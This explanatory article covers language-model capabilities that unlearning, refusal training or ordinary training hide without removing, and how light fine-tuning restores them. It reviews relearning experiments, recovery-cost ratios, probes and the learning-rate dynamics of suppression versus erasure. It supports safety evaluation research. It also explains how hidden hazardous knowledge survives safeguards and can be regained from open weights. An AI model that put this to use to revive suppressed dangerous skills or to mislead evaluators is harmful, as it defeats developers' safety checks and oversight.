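# Suppressed rather than removed capabilities and their reemergence after fine-tuning

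## When a missing capability is hidden, removed or was never there

A suppressed capability is one that a language model does not show but can regain with far less training than a comparable model would need to learn it from scratch. Suppression can be a side effect of ordinary training or the result of a deliberate attempt to make a model safer. It matters mainly for safety testing. Developers and regulators often judge a model by its answers to test questions, and a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the model actually lacks that knowledge.

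Suppose a developer gives three models the same four-option multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, and all of them score about 25%, the result of guessing. The first model never saw the relevant papers because its developer kept them out of the training text. The second learned the material, but a later procedure erased it. The third still has the knowledge, but later training stopped it from giving the answers. Training each model a little further on a few relevant documents can reveal the difference. The third model may soon answer well, while the other two have to learn the subject more or less from the beginning.

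### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, a program compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token. After each batch of text, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each shift is called a gradient step.

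Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a narrower set of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training, and a safety test always examines a particular checkpoint.

Developers commonly try to prevent misuse with refusal training or unlearning. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning uses a wide range of algorithms to train or edit a finished model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argued that the methods of both kinds then in use made a model less likely to use a capability but did not remove it.

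A capability that a short training run would restore is a more immediate problem in a model with open weights, because anyone can download the model and train it further. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so users can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that as a service.

Researchers can seldom read knowledge directly from a network's weights, but they can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can then train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to test what information the activations contain. If the probe can predict the birthplaces of people left out of the probe's training data, the network still encodes birthplaces, regardless of how it answers questions about them.

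### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability here means what a model can do when properly prompted or lightly trained. Propensity means what it tends to do in ordinary use, including whether it refuses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is unclear what trying would mean for a language model. In practice, evaluators try to draw out capabilities with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, which they call elicitation.

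Capability and propensity also affect test scores differently. More capability never lowers a score, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with too little or too much risk aversion both choose badly. It also describes a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which would do poorly at persuasion tasks despite having the skill. When the researchers deliberately shifted the propensities of models from six families, propensity and capability together predicted the results better than either did alone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Among the sources of systemic risk, the code lists capabilities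 such as offensive hacking separately from propensities such as lawlessness.

A model that refuses every question on the biology test shows a propensity to refuse, and its score is not evidence that it knows no biology. A bad prompt can produce the same misleading failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question, and lists prompt format, context length and output restrictions among the things that can lower a model's score. A better prompt fixes that kind of failure without changing the weights. In suppression, however, training has changed the weights so that the right answer is unlikely, and clear instructions and a few worked examples may not elicit it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because adversarial prompts sometimes get past refusal training without any change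 to the model.

Catastrophic forgetting is the unintended loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. Fine-tuning data are usually narrower than pretraining data, and performance on whatever they leave out can decline. The term describes why performance fell, but leaves open whether the skill was suppressed or removed. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a drop in a model's outputs does not imply that the information behind them is gone.

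Two models can score almost the same after unlearning but differ greatly in how much they regain through relearning, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a capability was removed or only hidden. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, through a hundred successive unlearning requests, using a method that trains the model on random labels in place of the true ones. Accuracy on the forget set, the data that the model is supposed to lose, fell from 78.9% to 0.1%, but a brief round of relearning brought it back to 80.8%. In another run, with larger unlearning steps, accuracy fell to 0.0% and relearning raised it only to 4.3%.

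In the second result, the procedure wrecked the model rather than successfully removing the capability. Accuracy on the text that the model was supposed to keep also dropped to zero and recovered only to 2.8%. For this reason, Xu and colleagues reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for cases in which the lasting damage stays within the forget set.

### Models whose history is known

Outsiders rarely know whether a commercial model scores low because a capability was hidden, removed or never there. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) avoided this problem by building models with known histories from two small networks, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The facts to be learned were the birth cities of invented people. There were twelve possible cities, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. One model learned the cities of 108 people. A never-taught model went through the same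 training without the records of 48 of them. To make a suppressed model, Kaleem applied an unlearning method to the upper layers of the model that had learned all 108, keeping its lower layers frozen. The lower layers therefore kept everything they had encoded about the 48 people, no matter how rarely the model named their cities.

Kaleem then tested which measurements could distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught one, scoring each measurement on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Answers to the original or paraphrased questions scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89. Relearning, measured by fine-tuning each model on half of the forgotten people and testing its improvement on the other half, scored 0.65 to 0.80.

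The suppressed models also gave correct answers far less probability than a model that had never been taught them. If a model has had no training on a person, nothing should push that person's true birthplace below other cities in its ranking. On GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one chance in 8,000, while the suppressed models averaged −28 and −46, both less than one in a trillion. General damage explains some of this gap, since correct answers about people none of the models had learned about also lost probability, but a clear remainder was specific to the forgotten facts. These results come from tiny models, one-word facts and a single way of hiding them, freezing the lower layers, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

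Kaleem's set contains no separate example of a removed capability. The omission makes sense because the usual test of removal is how closely a model resembles one that never learned the capability. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", applies this standard strictly and says the unlearned model should be approximately equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. If the forgotten data also contributed to a useful skill, the unlearned model must lose that skill too, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. A method designed to preserve the skill may be valuable, but the paper would call it suppression or editing.

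Training a model to match the outputs of one that never had a capability does not necessarily remove that capability. Lee and colleagues pretrained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the advantage came from the weights that the bilingual model had started with.

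### The cost of recovery

These experiments suggest a working definition. Let R be the amount of training, in gradient steps, tokens or computing power, that brings a model to a set score. Measure R for the treated model, then for an ignorant baseline, meaning a comparable model that has trained without the knowledge in question, and divide:

recovery-cost ratio = R (treated model) ÷ R (ignorant baseline)

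A ratio near 0 means that the capability was suppressed. A ratio near 1 means that it was removed, or at least that the treated model needs about as much training to acquire it as a model that never had it. In an invented example, an unlearned model reaches 60% on the biology test after 100 gradient steps, while the ignorant baseline needs 5,000. The ratio is 100/5,000, or 0.02, so the unlearning at most hid the material. If the unlearned model had needed 4,800 steps, the ratio would be 0.96. There are serious objections to inferring from quick recovery that the same knowledge was in the weights all along.

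*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) applied the same ratio to image classifiers before the current work on language models, calling it the Anamnesis Index. The baseline was a network trained from scratch without the forgotten class. On one set of images, one of the paper's methods cut accuracy on the forgotten class from 87% to 5% and had an index of 0.11, while another cut it to 0% and had an index of 0.81. The first method had therefore left a good deal of information about the class in the network. The index can also be far above 1. It passed 200 in a few tests where the baseline relearned the class almost immediately, making the denominator very small.

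Later measurements on language models give an idea of typical ratios. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games and compared those that had once known how to answer a check with those that had never received a training signal for it. The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the set level, giving ratios of 0.05 to 0.2. The ratios were about 0.09 to 0.25 for a rule of chemical notation and roughly 0.4 to 1.25 for subject–verb agreement in web text, but removal never pushed the agreement skill down to the level of the never-taught models. A ratio near 1 is weak evidence of removal when the treated model had lost little of the skill.

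The same experiments show why the baseline has to be comparable to the model being tested. The never-taught chess models, starting from their most advanced checkpoints, learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a randomly initialised network needed, or 3% to 8% counting the warm-up steps before the new material. They had already learned a lot about chess from everything else in the games. An evaluator who used an untrained network as the baseline would get a ratio close to 0 and wrongly conclude that these models were hiding the skill.

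Even with a proper baseline, R depends on the recovery training data, the budget and the target score, as well as on the model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks that learn logical formulas and are simple enough for researchers to read the weights directly. They erased one clause of a formula by three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. Task-vector subtraction subtracts the weight change that learning the clause produces. Distillation trains a student network to learn from the original on the other clauses only. They then counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the network again recognised the clause 80% of the time, up to a limit of 60 epochs.

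| Erasure method | Recovery training on the erased clause | On all clauses | On the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs never got there |
| Task-vector subtraction | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% never got there |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | never within 60 | never within 60 |

The entries are medians. An evaluator limited to 20 epochs of fine-tuning, with no examples of the erased clause, would probably have concluded that the clause had been removed from the gradient-ascent networks, although seven epochs on the right examples restored it.

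Training on material about the right subject is not always the most effective way to restore a capability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that after one run of gradient ascent on a benchmark of invented facts, further training on text about the same topic recovered nothing, while text with similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords in a few updates. The amount of material also matters. When Marosi and Antal returned only a tenth of the withheld chess material, models that had once had the skill reached the set level in 51 of 52 cases, compared with 5 of 13 for models that had never been taught it.

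Chundawat and colleagues noticed that some unlearned networks regained much of their accuracy within a few steps but then took very long to reach the original level. Such a network looks suppressed if the target score is low, but can look closer to clean if the target is high. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, and a single ratio means little unless the evaluator also reports the recovery data, the budget and the target.

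## Solutions that fade or stay masked during training

A capability can also disappear from a model's behaviour during ordinary training, without any attempt to hide it. Many tasks have more than one solution, and a network may learn one early and later rely on another. The early solution is transient if the network stops using it as training continues. A solution is masked if the network has at least partly learned it, but it has little effect on the output because another solution determines what the network does. In both cases, the network can keep improving at the training task, so the usual training curves do not show the change.

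Most of the evidence concerns two ways a model can answer a question. In-context learning uses examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. If a prompt defines three invented words, a model can say what one of them means only by looking back at the definitions. In-weights learning uses associations memorised during training, as when a model names the capital of France with no hint in the prompt.

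### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the design behind current language models) on a task the networks could solve in two ways. Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

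The researchers used two kinds of test sequence to tell the methods apart. In one, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random for each sequence, so memorised labels were useless and a network could score above 50% only by reading the examples. In the other, they left the ninth character out of the examples, so only memorised labels could help.

Accuracy on the relabelled sequences rose to a peak, then fell until in-context learning had disappeared. Accuracy on the memory test rose slowly, and the training loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for up to 50 million steps. The decline is surprising because the network could solve every training sequence by copying from the examples, without needing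 to memorise.

Making the networks deeper did not reliably prevent the decline of in-context learning. The decline was slower when there were more characters to learn, and it came later when some characters were much more common than others, as some words are in ordinary language. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, at least for as long as the experiments ran, but the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. In-context learning was also transient on all eight datasets that the researchers built by replacing the images with numerical representations of tokens from the LLaMA language models.

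These are early results, but other groups have since found similar declines in several artificial tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, reports the same rise and fall in a simple five-class classification problem.

### Telling the strategies apart

The 2023 experiments showed that behaviour changed, but not what had happened inside the network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough for its internal workings to be analysed. It had two layers of eight attention heads each, which move information from one position in the input to another. It had no MLP layers, which most transformers use to process each position separately. Each sequence had only two labelled images before the query, the image that the network had to label. The images came from a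 set of 12,800 characters, many of them rotated or mirrored versions of others.

The researchers used four kinds of test sequence:

| Test | Change from the training sequences | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The labels are 0 and 1, whatever the characters' usual labels | High accuracy requires in-context learning |
| Nothing to copy | Neither the query character nor its label appears in the examples | High accuracy requires memory alone |
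| Label only | The right label appears, but beside the wrong character | High accuracy requires memory, possibly helped by seeing the label |
| Swapped labels | The two example characters exchange labels | Accuracy near 1 means that the examples determine the answer; near 0, that memory does |

The network never became good at pure recall. When the right label was not in the examples, it chose that label only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for guessing. But when the right label was one of the two in the examples, it picked it 98.7% of the time. It had learned a hybrid strategy that uses memory to choose among the labels in the prompt. The paper calls this context-constrained in-weights learning.

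In-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. Early in this period, the network followed the examples when the labels were swapped. Later its answers were evenly divided, and eventually it followed memory every time. Ordinary training sequences could not have revealed this shift, because both strategies give the same answer on them. Towards the end of the period, in-context learning was a masked solution. The network could still use it when memory was no help, but it usually followed memory when the two disagreed.

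### What the network keeps and what it overwrites

In-context learning in this network depends on both layers. A first-layer head copies information about each image to the position of the label that follows it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, finds the label whose copied image information matches the query and copies that label to the output.

In the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still find a matching label and copy it, but the first-layer heads now draw on the label itself instead of the image before it. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not directly confirm, that the first-layer heads convert each label into a typical representation of the character it belongs to, which the second layer can compare with the query.

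They tested the division of labour between the layers by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same training run. First they replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint with those from the end of training. This changed almost nothing, except at the very beginning of the run. The checkpoints where in-context learning was strongest could still perform it with a second layer from long after the ability had faded. Then they put the first layer and input weights from one checkpoint into later ones, and the network kept behaving as it had at the earlier checkpoint. The switch between strategies therefore came from the first layer.

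Training thus keeps part of the faded solution and overwrites part of it. The components that match and copy survive because the hybrid strategy also uses them, but the first-layer heads that once supplied them with the right information now do something else. The weight swaps do not show whether those heads retain any trace of their old function.

Sharing the second layer may also explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers changed the labels for every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the trained second layer from an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed.

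That finished layer might have been useful because it came from a network that had once used in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on data that the hybrid strategy could solve. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that run also allowed in-context learning to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. So for part of its training, a network that had never been trained to learn from examples contained half of what in-context learning requires. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

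### Why the early solution gives way

One explanation is that in-context learning and memorisation compete for limited space inside the network. In the 2023 paper, in-context learning declined more slowly in networks with wider internal representations. When the researchers trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning. Width therefore probably slowed the decline by reducing competition, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary. In-context learning also lasted longer when they penalised large weights in the MLP layers, where other work had located memorised information, but not when they penalised only the attention layers.

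The 2025 paper expresses the competition as a small mathematical model. Let E₁ be the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of the hybrid strategy:

E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

total loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors represent parts of the network, and the starred versions are their target values. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The third vector is a for in-context learning and d for the hybrid strategy. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so an error vanishes only when all three vectors are right together. The final term adds a penalty, set by α, for having both a and d.

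The number μ puts in-context learning at a small, permanent disadvantage. When μ is above zero, the total loss can reach zero only if the hybrid strategy is perfect and a has shrunk to zero. But in the simulations a has only 20 entries and d has 160, so training finds a first. In-context learning therefore appears early, then disappears as d catches up.

If μ is zero, the faster strategy becomes dominant and stays dominant. In-context learning is normally at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. To test this, the researchers removed the disadvantage by putting an exact copy of the query image among the examples, and in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer network, although in-context learning declined more slowly there without the change, and the decline had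 not finished by the end of the run.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe competition between whole algorithms instead of network parts. They trained transformers on sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. A weighted mixture of four simple algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly. Some estimated the current process from the sequence alone, and others matched it to the most similar processes from training. As the weights shifted towards the second group, the networks performed worse on unfamiliar processes.

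On a rival account, training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had to infer a linear rule from a series of examples. The training rules came from a fixed set of M rules. A network could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any such rule, or memorise the M rules and work out which one applied. Memorising gives lower error on the training rules but fails on new ones.

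With very few rules, the networks moved directly to memorisation. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their error on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 or more rules, they converged to ridge regression and remained there.

To explain this pattern, Carroll and colleagues borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics. After n training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

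cost ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity and the solution with the lower cost is favoured. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than its rival's but a λ that is 20 lower. After 1,000 examples, the extra loss costs it 10 and its simplicity saves it about 138, so it is ahead. After 100,000 examples the figures are 1,000 and about 230, and the more accurate solution is ahead.

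The researchers estimated λ for their trained networks. As they predicted, the memorising solution became more complex than ridge regression at around the number of rules where transience began. Above 32 rules, however, its estimated complexity unexpectedly stopped rising. The formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas networks learn by gradient descent, so the paper treats it as a guide to the general pattern.

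*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. Its model closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of task, with only three fitted parameters for each. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorisation grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

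The two papers differ on whether models always switch from a general solution to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues saw no departure from ridge regression when there were enough rules, and list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons. In a different task, estimating the contents of an urn from a series of draws, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorisation even with very many urns. In their model, a general solution can still last indefinitely if memorising offers almost no advantage.

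Competition and the loss–complexity trade-off are partly compatible. Both require the later solution to have a lower eventual loss, and both fit the experiment with identical images. They differ more in what they show about the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off model predicts outputs without looking inside the network, so it cannot determine whether the weights still contain an abandoned solution. The weight swaps are better evidence on that question, although they come from one very small design.

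Wider internal representations slowed the loss of in-context learning in the 2023 experiments, but wider MLP layers made memorisation more likely in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, so neither account gives a simple rule about model size.

### Features that another feature masks

In the experiments so far, a network learned a solution and then stopped using it. A fast-learned feature can also prevent a slower one from developing fully. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how this happens in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among labels. When a network assigns probability p to the correct label, the training signal from that example is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 50 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

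Suppose a network can recognise the cows in its training photographs either by their shape or by the grass they stand on. If it learns to use grass first, it soon labels almost every photograph correctly and with high confidence. This leaves little training signal for learning to use shape, even though shape would work just as well on these photographs and much better on a cow at the beach.

The paper demonstrates the effect with two groups of points on a plane. In one arrangement, a network had to use both horizontal and vertical position to separate the groups. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned to rely on horizontal position alone. Longer training and several common adjustments did not change this, but penalising very confident outputs did, because it kept some training signal for vertical position.

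The paper also proves a version of this result. When two features are linked, strengthening the stronger one further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights, so it does not directly apply to language models.

Further training can uncover a starved feature, such as shape, only if the network learned something about it in the first place. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes to measure how much of an unused feature remains. They trained image classifiers on pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. After a network had learned to report one of these, probes could still identify the other two more often than chance, but less accurately than in the same network before training, so training had partly suppressed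 them.

Training sometimes also made features harder to read even when they would have been useful. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could read colour almost without error, but shape was much harder to read, in some layers harder than before training. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which was also the order from easiest to hardest to read in an untrained network.

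The untrained network is an important baseline because a probe can identify colour even in a network that has learned nothing. Random weights still pass on much of the information in a picture, so finding an unused feature with a probe is weak evidence that the network ever learned to use it.

Hermann and Lampinen gave small networks an easy clue and a difficult one, which required combining several inputs. The difficult clue was right 90% of the time, but the networks relied on the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the difficult clue reliably only from networks that were using it, and more powerful probes did little better. The individual inputs were still fairly easy to read from the other networks, so those networks had kept some of the information the difficult clue required but not the computation that combined it.

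### Features learned before performance improves

A network can also learn useful features before they noticeably reduce its loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks such as adding binary numbers and searching graphs. On several tasks, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. During the flat period, probes could already detect some of the intermediate results the task requires, such as the carried digits in addition. The paper calls these quiet features.

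A network that added 16-digit binary numbers used the carry information it represented. Erasing that information raised the network's loss from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. Erasing another feature, a digit from the first number, had no effect in this network, but it did have an effect in networks that added longer numbers.

Quiet features resemble masked ones in that a probe finds information that the network's score doesn't reflect, but with quiet features no other solution is determining the output. In addition problems, for example, a network that represents some of the carried digits can make little use of them until it can do the rest of the sum, and the loss falls when it learns the missing steps. If a little more training then produces the ability, the network is completing it for the first time.

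Naidu and colleagues also found that, after performance had improved, many quiet features became harder to read in networks trained with more computing power. The networks may have begun to represent the same information differently, but the researchers did not investigate this.

### Evidence from language models

The experiments on fading in-context learning used small networks and artificial tasks. None shows a large language model losing the ability through longer training. In 2023 Singh and colleagues suggested that nobody had reported this because language contains many different words, most of them rare. Both properties slowed the decline in their experiments. They warned that the ability might still fade if developers trained small models for longer.

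Language models sometimes get worse at a specific skill while improving overall. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which should end with "Ann". They tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. At first the models chose between the two names at about chance level. The accuracy of the version with 160 million weights then fell to 32% at step 2,000, before recovering to nearly perfect. Its loss on general text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further training runs of this model showed the same accuracy dip.

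The dip occurred because some attention heads learned early to copy the repeated name to the output, when the head that later counteracts them had barely begun to work. Transplanting the fully trained version of that head into the early checkpoint closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences, depending on model size. The models had not mastered the task before the dip, so this was a temporary failure while the models were learning the skill. It is evidence that a skill can get worse while the overall loss improves in a real language model, but not that a finished capability can fade and remain hidden.

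### How quickly a faded solution returns

No one appears to have directly measured how quickly a network relearns a solution that faded naturally, compared with a network that never had it. Without that measurement, it is impossible to calculate a recovery-cost ratio for in-context learning in these experiments.

Singh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they combined the finished second layer with a new first layer, the network developed in-context learning much faster, but this test did not measure how fast the complete network would recover it. They also took late checkpoints from the run that had allowed only the hybrid strategy and continued training them on ordinary sequences. In-context learning did not appear, even though it would have worked on those sequences. But in some small networks with MLP layers, it faded and later returned without any change in the training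 data.

Another of their experiments could provide a baseline. They trained a network whose first-layer heads could not attend to the previous position, which prevented in-context learning from developing, but the hybrid strategy emerged almost as usual. One could remove that restriction, then train both this network and an ordinary one on sequences that require in-context learning. Comparing the two would show how much the faded solution helps.

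In the closest existing measurement, Luo and colleagues studied rules that networks had been fine-tuned to suppress. They found that early in fine-tuning, the networks could relearn most of these rules much faster than new networks learned them, but they lost nearly all of that advantage if fine-tuning continued for long enough.

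## Why fine-tuning changes behaviour before it erases knowledge

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour first, then erodes the knowledge behind it much more slowly. If training stops after the behaviour has changed but before the knowledge is gone, the model has a suppressed capability. Luo and colleagues give the most detailed account of this interval, using an artificial grammar so that they could delete particular rules and track what happened to those rules inside the network.

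### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The grammar builds every sequence as a tree. It starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, for four rounds in total. The 16 symbols at the end are the tokens given to the network. In the main version, each symbol has six equally likely replacements at each level, which work like synonyms. No pair can come from two different symbols, so the 16 tokens determine the whole tree. There are about 11 trillion valid sequences, far too many for the network to memorise.

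Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. They then deleted three of the six replacements for every symbol at every level, and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and there was no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones. The researchers followed the deleted rules with three separate measures:

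| Measure | Test | After suppression | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Count the deleted rules in sequences that the network writes | Nearly zero, down from 50% | Still nearly zero |
| Representation | Swap a kept rule for a deleted synonym and compare the network's activations | Activations barely change | Activations change more and more, as they would for a different symbol |
| Use in context | Put deleted rules early in a sequence, then test the prediction of a last token that follows the kept rules | Close to the best possible | Increasingly poor |

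The last two changes began at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more training than it took to suppress generation. For a long time, a probe trained to identify symbols from the kept replacements alone could also identify them from the deleted ones, which confirmed the result.

Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, in which about half the rules were deleted ones. The network wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules. This half usually fitted the first, so the network could still process the deleted rules even though it rarely used them. An evaluator who relied on such prompts would have concluded that the rules were gone.

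### How the two speeds arise

Suppression is fast because the training signal keeps pointing the same way. In a simplified version of the network, with fixed internal features and a trainable output layer, the first gradient step is proportional to the change in the correct next-token probabilities:

signal ∝ p(after deletion) − p(before deletion)

For a rule at level ℓ of the tree, counting up from the tokens, the size of this difference is roughly proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of replacements kept per symbol. If the time to suppress a rule is inversely proportional to the difference, it grows as k^(ℓ/2). With three replacements kept, k^(ℓ/2) is about 1.7 at the bottom level and 9 at the top, so the top rules should take about five times as long to suppress. The measured curves fit this pattern well.

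The derivation holds only for the bottom level. At higher levels, the correct probabilities depend on combinations of symbols that a simple output layer cannot read, and the loss has already begun to change when those rules start to fade. When the researchers fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network, it matched the real one only at the bottom level. They regard the formula's success at higher levels as an open problem.

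Luo and colleagues propose that erasure has a different cause, random drift in the weights. They think the fine-tuning gradient, on average, neither damages nor protects the representations of the deleted rules. But each batch of training data is a random sample, so the updates fluctuate around their average, and over a long run these fluctuations move the weights away from their starting values.

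The difference in speed follows from how such movements add up. The researchers used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update so that its size is roughly the learning rate, η, however large or small the gradient is. If every update moves a weight in the same direction, the distances simply add. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels. Each step then adds about η² to the expected squared distance, which makes tη² after t steps, and the typical distance is the square root of that:

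steady gradient: distance ≈ η × t

accumulated noise: distance ≈ η × √t

Suppose that suppression requires a movement of size a and erasure a movement of size b. Solving for the number of steps gives:

steps to suppress ≈ a / η

steps to erase ≈ (b / η)²

A tenfold lower learning rate therefore makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and erasure 100 times as many. In a hypothetical example, a network stops using a rule after 100 steps and loses its representation of the rule after 100,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes 1,000 steps and erasure takes 10 million, so the rule stays hidden but intact for about 100 times as many steps.

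A lower learning rate also does less damage if training stops as soon as the behaviour has changed. At learning rate η, the change takes about a/η steps, during which noise moves the weights by about η × √(a/η), or √(aη). A tenfold lower rate therefore leaves roughly a third as much random movement. Developers usually fine-tune with much lower learning rates than they use in pretraining, which makes a newly suppressed capability more likely to remain in the weights.

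Luo and colleagues tested the scaling with three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. The generation curves coincided when plotted against η × t, where t is the number of steps, and the representation curves coincided when plotted against η² × t. They also found that, late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew with the square root of t.

Another test used a loss that ignored any wrong token whose probability was already very low. Training then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, and the model's rate of using them levelled off at a small value. Their representations still decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not causing the decay.

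### Weight decay and a pull towards the old weights

Many training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. Luo and colleagues found that the representations disappeared earlier when this time was shorter than the time noise alone needed to erase them. Weight decay did not change how quickly the network stopped using the deleted rules.

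The hundredfold figure in the example does not apply when weight decay is the main cause of erasure. The time to erase is then proportional to 1/η instead of 1/η², so a tenfold lower learning rate lengthens it only tenfold.

Pulling every weight a small fraction of the way back to its pretrained value at each step has the opposite effect. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run, yet generation of the deleted rules fell just as fast and stayed low. Keeping a model close to its pretrained weights is a sensible way to protect its useful skills, but it can also preserve a dangerous skill that the model no longer shows.

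Relearning speed was an imperfect guide to the state of the representations. When the researchers retrained the network on the full grammar, later checkpoints took longer to recover, and this slowdown began while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. Fine-tuning had kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. At the bottom level, recovery from every checkpoint was slower than learning from random weights, because an untrained network learns those rules within a few steps and has no suppression to reverse. These relearning results come from a single run.

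### A bilingual model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched randomly between English and French between sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French largely disappeared from its output well before step 100.

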